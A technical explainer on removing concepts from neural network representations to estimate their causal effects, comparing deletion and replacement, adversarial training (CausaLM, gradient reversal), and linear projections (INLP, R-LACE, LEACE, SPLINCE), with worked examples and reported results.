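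Deletion and replacement gave different results for another question, about two volunteers at a bake sale. A low-income man asks for help with the measurements, a rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the model has to say which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always answered that this could not be determined. When the researchers deleted the mention of wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. When they swapped the men's wealth instead, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one. Claude's answers stayed the same after either edit. The two edits measured different effects because deletion changed whether the question mentioned wealth, while the swap changed only who had it. Matton and colleagues attribute the swap result to social bias and the deletion result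 to safety training, which seems to make the GPT models more reluctant to judge people when a question mentions their social identity.

Deletion from the input is also more vulnerable to recovery. A language model has learned from a great deal of text that leaves things unsaid, so it may be able to guess what was deleted without being retrained. Suppose an editor deletes an applicant's race from a job application but leaves the name, which can also indicate race. Feder and colleagues, for example, use names to indicate race in their sentences, and change race by replacing "Sara" with "Nia". A model that infers race from the name might treat the edited application much as it treated the original, and comparing the two would then understate how much race affects its output.

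The two-concept example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model outputs Z when the input states it and otherwise guesses from W. Deleting Z changes the model's answer for only 20% of inputs, while replacing Z with a different value changes it for all of them. Replacement is safer because the new input still states a value for Z, so the model doesn't guess from W.

But replacement can't rule out the influence of correlated concepts. The model may still infer the original race from the name, or it may react to a combination of name and race that it has rarely seen. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts correlate, and suggest changing several concepts at once. Changing the name along with the race would probably prevent the inference, but the result would also include any other effects of the name, such as the effect of the social class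 it suggests.

In some fields, the effect of replacing a concept's value with another is hard to interpret. For questions from medical licensing exams, Matton and colleagues only deleted concepts, because they could not easily judge what a new clinical value would imply. One of their examples is a change from 30 to 35 in a patient's LVEF, the percentage of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Deletion avoids that problem, but symptoms and test results tend to be correlated, so a model may be able to guess a deleted finding from those that remain.

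## Can adversarial training forget one concept and keep its correlates?

Adversarial training can make a concept much harder to recover while leaving a correlated concept readable, but it does not guarantee that the first concept is gone. During training, the encoder (the part of the network that turns an input into a representation) learns to make a classifier for the first concept fail, but a new classifier trained after the encoder is finished often succeeds.

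### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced the usual technique, gradient reversal, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* to solve a different problem. They wanted a network trained on labeled images of one kind, such as computer-generated ones, to classify unlabeled images of another kind, such as photographs. The encoder's output therefore had to be useful for classification without revealing which kind of image it came from. In concept removal, Z replaces the kind of image.

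Networks learn by gradient descent. For every weight, the training program computes how fast the loss, a measure of prediction error, would rise if the weight increased. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With gradient reversal, each round of training goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes representations for a batch of inputs.
2. A task classifier predicts the task label from each representation, and a second classifier, the adversary, predicts Z.
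3. Gradient descent adjusts each classifier's weights to lower that classifier's own loss.
4. The gradients of both losses pass back to the encoder. On the way, the adversary's gradient goes through a gradient reversal layer, which multiplies it by −λ.
5. The encoder's weights move in the direction that lowers the task loss and, because of the flipped sign, raises the adversary's loss.

As a formula, the encoder's update is

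θ ← θ − μ(∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_Z/∂θ),

where θ stands for the encoder's weights, μ is the step size, and λ sets how much the adversary's failure counts relative to success at the task. The reversal layer has no effect when the representation passes forward to the adversary. As Ganin and Lempitsky point out, without the minus sign the encoder would learn to make the two kinds of image easier to tell apart.

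### CausaLM's loss

Feder and colleagues, who follow the later paper *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), use gradient reversal to build the second encoder that their estimates of a concept's effect require. They take a copy of BERT and continue its training with a loss of four terms:

L = L_words + L_sentences + L_W − λL_Z

The first two terms come from BERT's original training, in which it learned to predict masked words from their context and whether one sentence followed another. They train the encoder to keep representing language in general. L_W is the loss of a classifier that predicts the control concept W, so lowering it keeps W predictable from the representation. L_Z is the loss of the adversary, which tries to predict Z. The minus sign trains the encoder to raise that loss by making Z unpredictable from the representation.

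In the gender experiments, the adversary predicted the gender of the person in a sentence, and the control classifier predicted that person's race. In the adjective experiments, the adversary predicted whether a masked word was an adjective, and the control classifier labelled the parts of speech of all other words. Feder and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout. They finish this adversarial training before they train the classifier whose predictions they want to explain, so the adversary never competes directly with that classifier's task.

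### How correlation brings the two concept terms into conflict

In the two-concept example, where Z and W match in 80% of inputs, an adversary can use w to predict Z. The encoder can therefore raise L_Z by deleting w, but this also raises L_W. Whether the encoder keeps w depends on λ and the kind of adversary.

Suppose that L_W and L_Z measure cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It is close to 0 for a classifier that is confident and right, and ln 2 (about 0.69) for one that can only guess between two equally likely answers. A classifier that is right 80% of the time, and knows it, has a loss of 0.50. The table gives the sum of the two concept terms, L_W − L_Z, for four representations with λ = 1. Training lowers this sum. (These figures are arithmetic from the set-up.)

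| Representation | Linear adversary | Adversary that can learn any pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both concepts: (z, w) | 0 | 0 |
| Delete both concepts: (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Delete z: (0, w) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Mix the two: w − 0.6z | −0.69 | 0 |

If the adversary can learn any pattern, the best representation is (0, w), the correct counterfactual. No encoder can do better at λ = 1, because L_Z can exceed L_W by at most the uncertainty about Z that remains once W is known, which is 0.50 here. With a linear adversary, the best representation is w − 0.6z. This number is positive exactly when W is present, so a linear classifier can predict W perfectly. The same threshold would predict Z correctly for 80% of inputs, but a linear adversary trained on cross-entropy does not learn it, because no weighting of the number gives a lower loss for Z than a constant guess. L_Z therefore stays at 0.69.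 A nonlinear classifier can still recover Z for every input, so training against a weak adversary favors an encoder that hides Z over one that removes it.

A larger λ can damage W even if the adversary is powerful. Deleting w as well as z raises L_Z by 0.19 and L_W by 0.69, so it lowers the total loss once λ exceeds about 3.6. Partial damage to w lowers the total loss at a somewhat smaller λ. If the concepts matched in 95% of inputs, complete deletion would lower the total loss once λ exceeded about 1.4. The more closely two concepts correlate, the smaller the λ at which training starts to erase both.

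L_W can also work against the removal of Z. If W is hard to detect in the input, the encoder can lower L_W by keeping Z, which predicts W in 80% of inputs. Removing Z to raise L_Z then makes the control classifier worse, even though the encoder has not removed any direct information about W.

### CausaLM's estimates and the true effects

In experiments published in 2021, Feder and colleagues used a version of BERT with 110 million parameters. For gender and race, they generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates and labelled each with the mood it conveys, such as anger or joy. For adjectives and topics, they used product and movie reviews labelled as positive or negative.

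Each experiment had a balanced, a gentle and an aggressive version, which differed in how strongly the treated concept correlated with the label. For gender and mood, the correlations were 0.001, 0.074 and 0.245, and those for race were similar. For adjectives and sentiment, they were 0.056, 0.4 and 0.76. Feder and colleagues also applied iterative null-space projection to gender and race:

| Treated concept | Setting | True effect | CausaLM | Null-space projection |
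|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
| | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | – |
| | Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | – |
| | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | – |

CausaLM's estimates are all within 0.039 of the true effects, and they correctly show that race has a much larger effect in the aggressive setting than in the other two. They are less reliable for small effects. In the balanced setting, the estimate for race is more than three times the true effect, and the estimate for gender is 45% too high. Comparing the average outputs for inputs with and without the concept gives far worse estimates for adjectives, such as 0.01 in the balanced setting.

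The projection's estimate for race in the balanced setting is 0.591, which is 42 times the true effect. Feder and colleagues suggest that the projection overestimates because it does nothing to preserve control concepts. But gender's own effect in the balanced setting was only 0.086, so losing gender along with race probably explains little of the estimate. The projection may have damaged other information, such as the mood words. It also used a logistic regression on the vector for one special token, while the original predictions came from a classifier that also read the vectors for individual words. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the change of classifier. Running the same logistic regression with nothing deleted would show how much.

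A bigger limitation for studying correlated concepts is that the three settings vary only the treated concept's correlation with the label, not its correlation with the control concept. Feder and colleagues filled the templates with names from lists sorted by gender and race, so gender and race may have been nearly independent. If so, the experiments with the most precise true effects were also the ones where the control concept was easiest to keep.

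### Adding controls and checking with probes

Topics are a harder case because they are correlated by construction. The topic model assigns each review a set of probabilities that sum to one, so a review that is less about one topic has to be more about others. Feder and colleagues removed the topic most typical of movie reviews and estimated its effect on sentiment predictions, first with one control topic and then with two:

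| Setting | One control | Two controls |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.207 | 0.190 |
| Gentle | 0.260 | 0.247 |
| Aggressive | 0.605 | 0.607 |

Feder and colleagues take the decreases as a sign that some of the effect measured with one control came from confounding information. That is plausible for the balanced and gentle settings, but the aggressive estimate rose slightly. The changes are also small, and there is no known true effect to compare them with. As a check, they compared movie and electronics reviews in the balanced setting. Removing the movie topic changed predictions more for movie reviews (0.207) than for electronics reviews (0.140), as one would expect.

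They also trained new probes on the original and the counterfactual representations. With the original BERT, some probes for the treated concept were almost 100% accurate. With the counterfactual representations, probes for gender and adjectives were only slightly better than chance, while accuracy fell less for race and topics. Accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. The adversarial stage therefore removed much more of the treated concepts than of the controls, but it also damaged the controls somewhat.

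Feder and colleagues describe these probes as a "sanity check". A probe shows whether one classifier can use the information in a representation, but not how the representation encodes it. They also warn that concepts they did not probe may have changed. The classifiers in their experiments had a single fully connected layer, so their probes would probably have missed a nonlinear trace like the one in w − 0.6z.

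Feder and colleagues also trained mood and sentiment classifiers on the aggressive data, where the treated concept helps to predict the label, and tested them on balanced data, where it does not. For gender, accuracy was 97.1% with the counterfactual representations and 92.4% with the original BERT. For topics, it was 74.2% and 58.4%. The classifiers that used the counterfactual representations thus relied less on the treated concept, even if those representations still contained traces of it.

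### What fresh classifiers recovered

The main objection to adversarial removal predates CausaLM and comes from Elazar and Goldberg. They trained an encoder on tweets to predict either sentiment, labeled by emoji, or whether a tweet mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to predict the tweet's author's race, gender or age from the same representation, and used gradient reversal to train the encoder to make the adversary fail. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its output. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary, with one hidden layer of 300 units.

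In the main experiments, each attribute was balanced and independent of the task label, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The adversary finished near 50% in every case. The attacker did better:

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, one adversary in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
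| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable information about race in the sentiment task (measured as accuracy above chance), but only a small part of the information about gender. In the sentiment task, the attacker's accuracy at predicting race rose to 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

Elazar and Goldberg also ran the race and sentiment experiment on data with the same 80:20 skew as the two-concept example, with sentiment as W and race as Z. Without an adversary, sentiment accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 67.4% on the balanced data, probably because sentiment was hard to read from the text and race was a useful substitute, so training favored keeping race in the representation. The attacker recovered race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary and 60.6% with one. With an adversary and balanced training data, it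 reached 56.0%. The attacker's own data was balanced in both cases, so it could not have predicted race from sentiment alone, and its higher accuracy after skewed training means that more information about race remained in the representation.

The attackers may still have used other correlates. An automatic method assigned the race labels using each author's location and the words in the tweet, so the labels were closely tied to dialect. Some of the tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly had dialect spellings such as "Naw". In a study of race's effect on a classifier, it would matter whether dialect counts as part of the treated concept or as a control to be kept.

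### Why a failed adversary is weak evidence

An adversary's accuracy shows how well one classifier can predict Z, so it sets a lower limit on how much of Z anyone can recover, but no upper limit. Ganin and Lempitsky state that for the adversary's loss to be informative, the adversary has to be the optimal classifier for the encoder's current representations. They also note that these representations keep changing during training, so the adversary always lags behind the encoder.

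An encoder with one weight is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose it outputs a·z, where a is the weight and z is +1/2 or −1/2 as before. The adversary multiplies this output by its own weight v and predicts "Z present" if the result is positive. Its predictions are all correct when a and v have the same sign and all wrong when the signs differ.

Let both weights start out positive. The reversed gradient lowers a until it falls below zero, which makes the adversary wrong every time. The adversary's training then lowers v below zero, and it is right again. Next the reversed gradient raises a above zero, and so on. With λ = 1 and equal, very small steps, a² + v² stays constant, so the two weights circle around the point where both are zero and never reach it. On a circle of radius 1, the adversary is right about 54% of the time. A new classifier would be right for every input at almost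 any moment, because a is almost never zero. (This is again arithmetic from the set-up. A real encoder has many weights and a task to perform, so its behaviour will be less extreme.)

In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the adversary's accuracy dropped and then fluctuated around 50%, which is consistent with circling but does not prove it. They also tried resetting the adversary's weights periodically, and training the adversary alone before connecting it to the encoder. Neither improved on their other methods, so circling may not be the whole explanation.

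Overfitting does not explain the gap either, because attackers could recover the protected attribute even from tweets the encoder was trained on. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the encoder's training data and tested them on the rest. The attackers were right for 58.1% to 64.3% of the test tweets, depending on the task and attribute. Rare words may be part of the explanation, since the adversary has few opportunities to correct how the encoder represents them. The words in tweets that attackers consistently got right were less frequent in the training data than the words in tweets on which they did no better than chance.

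Some later work still treats a failed adversary as proof that a concept was removed. *FADE* (2025), which removes concepts from image generators, argues that if a discriminator can't exceed 55% accuracy, no event can differ in probability by more than 0.1 between the two groups it tries to distinguish. This holds only if the best possible discriminator can't exceed 55%, but the paper concludes that removal was effective because the discriminator used in training came close to 50%. In Elazar and Goldberg's encoder, the adversary had scored 49.0%, but the attacker reached 56.0%, which by the same formula implies a difference of at least 0.12.

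### Stronger and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to reduce what an attacker could recover by strengthening the adversary. Giving it up to 8,000 hidden units reduced the attacker's accuracy for gender from 58.5% to 55.4%, but did not help for race in the sentiment task. Raising λ from 1 to 5 reduced the attacker's accuracy for age from 57.3% to 53.2%, but also lowered task accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. When λ was 5, the encoder for sentiment and race did not learn to predict sentiment at all.

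An ensemble of adversaries with different random starting weights gave more consistent gains. Each adversary can learn to use a different aspect of the representation, so the encoder has to hide Z from all of them. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With ten adversaries, the encoder could not learn the main task.

When race and sentiment were correlated in the data, larger adversaries made matters worse, raising the attacker's accuracy from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%. It was 70.8% with two adversaries and 58.6% with five, while sentiment accuracy fell from 76.8% to 71.5%. These large swings suggest that the outcome of a single training run is hard to predict. A later paper, *BLIND* (2022), which aims to reduce bias without demographic labels, reports that its initial attempts at adversarial training were "highly unstable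 and impractical".

### Results from 2026

More recent experiments show that adversarial ensembles can remove most of an attribute, but not dependably. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested several methods on chest X-rays, where the main task was to detect edema, a build-up of fluid. Without removal, a probe predicted the demographic attribute with an AUROC of 0.961, where 0.5 is chance. With an adversarial ensemble, this fell to between 0.521 and 0.771, depending on the setting, while the AUROC for edema fell from 0.840 to between 0.812 and 0.828. Only one of the three ensemble settings met the paper's standard for removal on the test data, and it had missed that standard on the development data, which researchers use to choose between settings. The experiment was exploratory, with one training run per setting. The paper also found that nonlinear probes detected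 demographic information that linear ones missed.

Adversarial training may protect mainly against attacks similar to those used in training. *BARRIER* (2026) tested attacks on image generators whose training was meant to remove a concept. Against one adversarially trained model, two attacks recovered the concept in 3.4% and 0% of attempts, but a third recovered it in 66.3%. All three succeeded less than 5% of the time against another adversarially trained model, so not every such model has this weakness.

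Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, describe adversarial erasure as often incomplete and potentially unstable to train. They also point out that if the information to be kept is statistically dependent on the concept to be removed, some of it may reveal that concept, and then even a better adversary cannot achieve both perfect preservation and perfect erasure. In the two-concept example, even the best adversary could push accuracy for Z below 80% only by making the encoder damage W.

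## What do linear projections guarantee, and what do they do to correlated concepts?

Some linear projections guarantee that, on the data used to compute them, no new linear probe trained in the usual way can recover the removed concept Z. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this. Researchers compute the projection from one layer's representations in a trained network and apply it before the next layer runs, which leaves the network's weights unchanged. But a control concept W that correlates with Z can predict Z by itself, so a projection can provide this guarantee only by changing how the representation encodes W.

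### Iterative null-space projection

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out*, builds its projection step by step:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the representations.
2. Project every representation onto the classifier's null space, which consists of the directions that have no effect on the classifier's output.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than the baseline.

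In the two-concept example, z alone best separates inputs with Z from inputs without it. The first round therefore turns (z, w) into (0, w), which is the correct counterfactual representation. But a new classifier can still use w to predict Z correctly for 80% of inputs, so the procedure continues and deletes w too. A frozen classifier that outputs W would then output 0.5 for every input, a change of 0.5 even though it ignores Z. (All figures for this example and its variants are arithmetic from the set-up.) Stopping after one round would have been right, but an analyst could have known this only by knowing that the second classifier was using W and not another copy of Z.

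INLP picks each direction because it predicts Z well, not because deleting it hides Z well. R-LACE, which Ravfogel and other colleagues published in 2022, optimises the deletion directly. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor, which has to recover the concept, and a linear map of limited rank, which has to prevent that. As a formula, R-LACE solves

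max over P [ min over v of loss(v; PE, Z) ],

where P is a projection that deletes a fixed number of directions and v is the predictor that reads the result. If P may delete only one direction in the two-concept example, the solution is to delete (1, 0.6), the difference between the average representations with and without Z. What remains is proportional to w − 0.6z. R-LACE thus keeps information about W that INLP would have destroyed, but mixes it with information about Z.

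### Why a probe may use the wrong features

Even the first direction that INLP deletes may be the wrong one, because the probe that finds it can give weight to features of a correlated task. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when Z's own features are enough to predict Z perfectly.

The proof concerns max-margin classifiers. Many different lines may separate two groups of points on a sheet of paper, and a max-margin classifier picks the one whose distance to the nearest point is largest. That distance is the margin, and the nearest points are the margin points. The result matters for ordinary probes because, when the groups are separable, logistic regression approaches the same line if it is trained for long enough.

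The lemma has four assumptions:

- The representation is frozen and consists of two separate blocks of numbers. One block, p, contains the features that Z causes, and the other, q, contains the features of the main task.
- A weighted sum of the numbers in p separates the inputs with Z from those without it.
- At the margin points of the best classifier that uses only p, a weighted sum of the numbers in q also separates the inputs with Z from those without it.
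- The data are centred on zero, so the classifiers need no constant term.

Under these assumptions, a max-margin probe for Z trained on both blocks always gives some weight to q.

The proof starts from the best classifier that uses only p, written v·p, and tilts it slightly towards q:

c(E) = α(v·p) + ‖v‖√(1 − α²)(e·q)

Here e is a unit vector along which q separates the margin points, and α is a number just below 1. The square root keeps the length of the weights the same, so the margins of the two classifiers are comparable. Tilting reduces each margin point's distance from the boundary by a fraction 1 − α, but adds an amount proportional to √(1 − α²), which is much larger than 1 − α when α is close to 1. At α = 0.99, the two quantities are 0.14 and 0.01. All the other points were farther from the boundary, so a small enough tilt does not bring any of them too close. The tilted classifier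 therefore has a larger margin, so a classifier that ignores q cannot be the max-margin one.

The two-concept example does not meet the third assumption, because all four combinations of Z and W lie equally close to the boundary. It would meet the assumption if z were ±1 instead of ±1/2 in the 20% of inputs where the concepts differ. The margin points are then the inputs where Z and W match, and w separates those perfectly. Tilting the probe from (1, 0) to the direction of (2, 1) raises the margin from 0.5 to 0.67, so INLP deletes (2, 1). Before the deletion, the second number was 0.5 for every input with W. Now it is 0.2 if Z is also present and 0.8 if Z is absent. For inputs without W, it is −0.8 if Z is present and −0.2 if Z is absent. A new linear probe trained with cross-entropy does no better than chance, so INLP stops after one round. It has damaged W, and a nonlinear probe can still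 recover Z for every input.

Kumar and colleagues show that if INLP's probe gives weight to both the concept features and the task features, the first projection mixes them, and later projections cannot undo this. They also show that if the probe gives weight only to the task features, the projection damages those and leaves the concept untouched, and that over many rounds the representation keeps shrinking and can eventually lose all its information.

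### Tests on four datasets

The lemma describes an idealised representation, and few networks keep a concept and a task in separate blocks. Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments that did not rely on its assumptions:

| Dataset | Task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "nobody" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
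| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | Does a sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

For each dataset, they made several versions that differed in how often the task label and the concept label agreed. They then trained a "clean" task classifier on inputs that all had the same value of the concept, so it had no reason to use the concept. Removing the concept should not affect such a classifier.

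INLP greatly reduced the frozen classifier's accuracy. On MultiNLI, the classifier guessed at random unless the task and concept labels had been uncorrelated. With correlated labels, accuracy on the two Twitter datasets dropped below 60%. On the synthetic text, accuracy fell to 50% in every version, and sooner when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping the projections early did not solve the problem. In the synthetic data, researchers can change a sentence's length directly and see how the classifier responds. When the labels agreed in 80% of inputs, the classifier's accuracy began to fall at the seventh projection. By then, the projections had made a clean classifier depend on the concept, and changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

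These results weaken the case for amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues remove a concept with INLP and infer from a drop in performance that the model used it. The drop could instead come from losing correlated features that INLP also deletes. Their comparison with removing random directions does not fully rule this out, because random directions are unlikely to coincide with those features. The loss of correlated features may also have contributed to INLP's overestimates in CausaLM's tests. It is less of a concern when performance does not drop, as when Elazar and colleagues removed information about where phrases start, because losing useful correlated features would have lowered performance.

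Kumar and colleagues also prove that, under similar assumptions, an adversarially trained encoder that keeps some of Z can hold the adversary to the same accuracy as one that removes Z, while giving the task classifier a larger margin. Training may then favour the encoder that keeps some of Z, and someone looking only at the adversary's accuracy could not tell.

To measure how far a trained classifier relies on the concept, they look at the inputs where the usual association between task and concept fails, such as contradictions without a negation word:

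spuriousness score = | 1 − accuracy on these inputs / a clean classifier's accuracy on them |

A classifier that gets 60% of these inputs right, when a clean one gets 80%, has a score of 0.25. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score compared with ordinary training, but left it well above zero. On the other three datasets it did not significantly improve the score, and on the synthetic text it raised the score from zero. It also raised the score of a classifier that started out clean.

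Elazar and Goldberg judged removal by whether a new classifier, or probe, could recover the concept, which can give an ambiguous result. On MultiNLI, adversarial training reduced the probe's accuracy only to about the rate at which the task and concept labels agreed. Kumar and colleagues point out that a probe could reach that accuracy from the task features alone, so a perfect removal could have given the same result. The spuriousness score avoids this ambiguity, and it showed that the task classifier still relied on negation.

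### Linear guardedness and LEACE

LEACE uses averages over all the data instead of training a probe whose margin might depend on a few unusual inputs. It guarantees linear guardedness, which *LEACE* proves is equivalent to zero covariance between Z and every number in the representation.

The proof first replaces covariances with averages. If Z is coded as 1 or 0, then for each number Eᵢ in the representation,

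Cov(Eᵢ, Z) = P(Z = 1) × (mean of Eᵢ when Z = 1 − overall mean of Eᵢ).

If a representation has zero covariance with a binary concept Z, its average is the same for inputs with Z and inputs without Z. No linear probe can then predict Z better than a constant guess, as measured by a convex loss such as cross-entropy. A linear probe's average output for each group equals its output for the group's average representation, so it is the same for both groups. Replacing every output with this average cannot raise the average loss, and it turns the probe into a constant guess. If the group averages differ, a probe can achieve lower cross-entropy than a constant guess by giving slightly higher scores to inputs that lie further in the direction from the average without Z to the average with Z.

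Any linear score computed from a guarded representation therefore also has the same average for inputs with Z and inputs without it. On new data, the two averages may differ. According to He and colleagues, the squared difference grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs used for fitting.

Many linear maps achieve guardedness, including one that sends every input to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the representation least, measured by the average squared distance between E and E′. *LEACE* gives it as a formula:

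E′ = E − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (E − μ)

Here μ is the average representation and Σ is the matrix of covariances between a representation's coordinates. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) "whitens" the data, meaning it rescales and rotates them so that they vary equally in all directions. P then picks out the part that covaries with Z, multiplying by Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original representation.

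For a binary concept, there is an equivalent recipe that needs only ordinary regression:

1. Find the least-squares linear prediction of Z from E.
2. Predict each number in E from that one prediction, again by least squares.
3. Subtract what step 2 predicted, and add back each number's average.

In the two-concept example, the best prediction of Z uses z alone. The best prediction of w from z is 0.6z, since their correlation is 0.6 and their variances are equal. LEACE therefore turns (z, w) into (0, w − 0.6z), the representation that hides Z from linear probes but not from nonlinear ones.

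A frozen classifier can give a wrong estimate of Z's effect even if it does not recover Z. Suppose it outputs 1/2 + w, which ignores Z. After LEACE it outputs 1/2 + w − 0.6z, which is 0.3 lower for every input with Z and 0.3 higher for every input without it. An analyst who averages the absolute changes would conclude that Z has an effect of 0.3, but its direct effect is zero. Averaging the changes before taking absolute values would give zero here, but it would also give zero for a classifier that outputs Z, even though LEACE moves all of that classifier's predictions to 0.5.

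The false effect grows with the correlation. If the concepts match in 95% of inputs, LEACE keeps w − 0.9z and changes the output of the classifier that ignores Z by 0.45. It would change the output of a classifier that depends only on Z by 0.5, so the two classifiers would be hard to tell apart in this experiment.

This error follows from the guarantee. In the original data, W is present in 80% of inputs with Z and 20% of those without it, so an accurate linear score for W has to be higher on average when Z is present. Linear guardedness requires the average score to be the same with and without Z. A score that still tracks W must therefore be lower for an input with Z than for an otherwise identical input without it.

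### LEACE on real representations

He and colleagues found the same pattern in chest X-rays, where Z is the presence of a chest tube and W is a collapsed lung. After LEACE removed the tube concept, a retrained linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information about the lung was still there in nonlinear form.

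The linear probe's errors also changed as expected from the two-concept example. Before the removal, the probe's AUROC for telling collapsed lungs from healthy ones was 0.063 higher when the collapsed lung had a tube than when it didn't. After the removal, it was 0.194 lower. In the two-concept example, w − 0.6z is 0.2 when both concepts are present but 0.8 when only W is, so W is harder to detect in inputs that also have Z.

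The damage was smaller for the CelebA photographs, where most pairs of attributes were weakly correlated. The part of the loss that came from comparing images with different values of Z averaged 0.011 to 0.014, depending on the image encoder. For the third of pairs with the strongest correlations, it was 0.031 to 0.039.

*LEACE* reports better results for a fairness application, using BERT's representations of short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear gender probes to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but took about a hundred times as long. The accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3% after LEACE. Its accuracy also differed less between men and women in the same profession, with the gap falling from 0.198 to 0.084.

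Refitting the profession classifier on the edited representations raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but also widened the gap to 0.158. Linear guardedness allows this because it equalises men's and women's average scores over all professions combined, while the gap is measured within each profession.

The choice of projection can also change the answer to a causal question. *LEACE* repeats an amnesic-probing experiment that removes 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict the tags better than the baseline. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Removing the tags with INLP affected BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, which suggests that the middle of the network depends most on parts of speech. With LEACE, the largest effect came at layer 11, near the end. The LEACE result is more credible because the edit was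 much smaller, but a small edit can still damage correlated concepts.

### Removal at every layer

After a removal at one layer, later layers may compute the concept again. To prevent this, *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE before every layer:

1. Fit LEACE to the representations that enter the first layer, and apply it.
2. Run the first layer on the edited representations.
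3. Fit a new LEACE map to the output, apply it, and run the next layer.
4. Continue until the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes the input to later layers. Maps fitted separately to the unedited network might miss information in representations altered by earlier edits. INLP would not suit this procedure because deleting dozens of dimensions at every layer would make a language model produce gibberish.

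The paper scrubbed parts of speech from LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models, and compared LEACE with an older method, spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL also achieves linear guardedness in the form tested. But it uses an ordinary perpendicular projection, which takes no account of correlations between the numbers in the representation. The table gives prediction error in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that knows only how common each token (a word or piece of a word) is:

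| Model | No removal | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* concludes that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect. The second conclusion seems right, because SAL raised LLaMA 7B's error by 2.55 bits and LEACE raised it by 1.04, although both methods remove the same linearly available information. Much of the increase under SAL must therefore come from other damage to the representation.

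LEACE's own figures may be too high for the same reason. Part of speech correlates with a word's identity and meaning, which a language model needs to predict the next word, and scrubbing alters these correlates again at every layer. After LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would, which is hard to attribute entirely to the loss of grammatical categories. The comparison with random directions does not rule out this damage, because those directions have no particular connection to parts of speech or their correlates. The paper acknowledges that concept scrubbing needs further validation and suggests testing it on narrower concepts.

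### SPLINCE

LEACE keeps its edit small but makes no use of labels for W. Holstege and colleagues add them in SPLINCE, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. SPLINCE imposes two conditions:

Cov(E′, Z) = 0

Cov(E′, W) = Cov(E, W)

It uses the linear map that changes the representation least while satisfying both conditions. The reasoning is that information about a task probably lies in the directions that covary with the task's label. For two binary concepts, a solution exists unless the covariances with Z and W point along the same line.

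SPLINCE and LEACE are both oblique projections. An oblique projection is like a shadow cast by light that hits a surface at an angle rather than from directly overhead. The direction of the light is the projection's kernel, the set of directions it deletes, and the surface is its range, where the projected points end up. Guardedness requires the kernel to contain the directions that covary with Z, but the range can still be chosen. LEACE uses the range that keeps the edit small, while SPLINCE first ensures that the range contains the directions that covary with W.

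The projection's range makes no difference if researchers retrain an unregularised linear classifier afterwards. Holstege and colleagues prove this for loss functions with a single minimum. If two projections differ only in their range, an invertible linear map can turn the representations produced by one into those produced by the other, and retraining adjusts the classifier's weights to compensate. In He and colleagues' X-ray experiments, the results of SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear probes.

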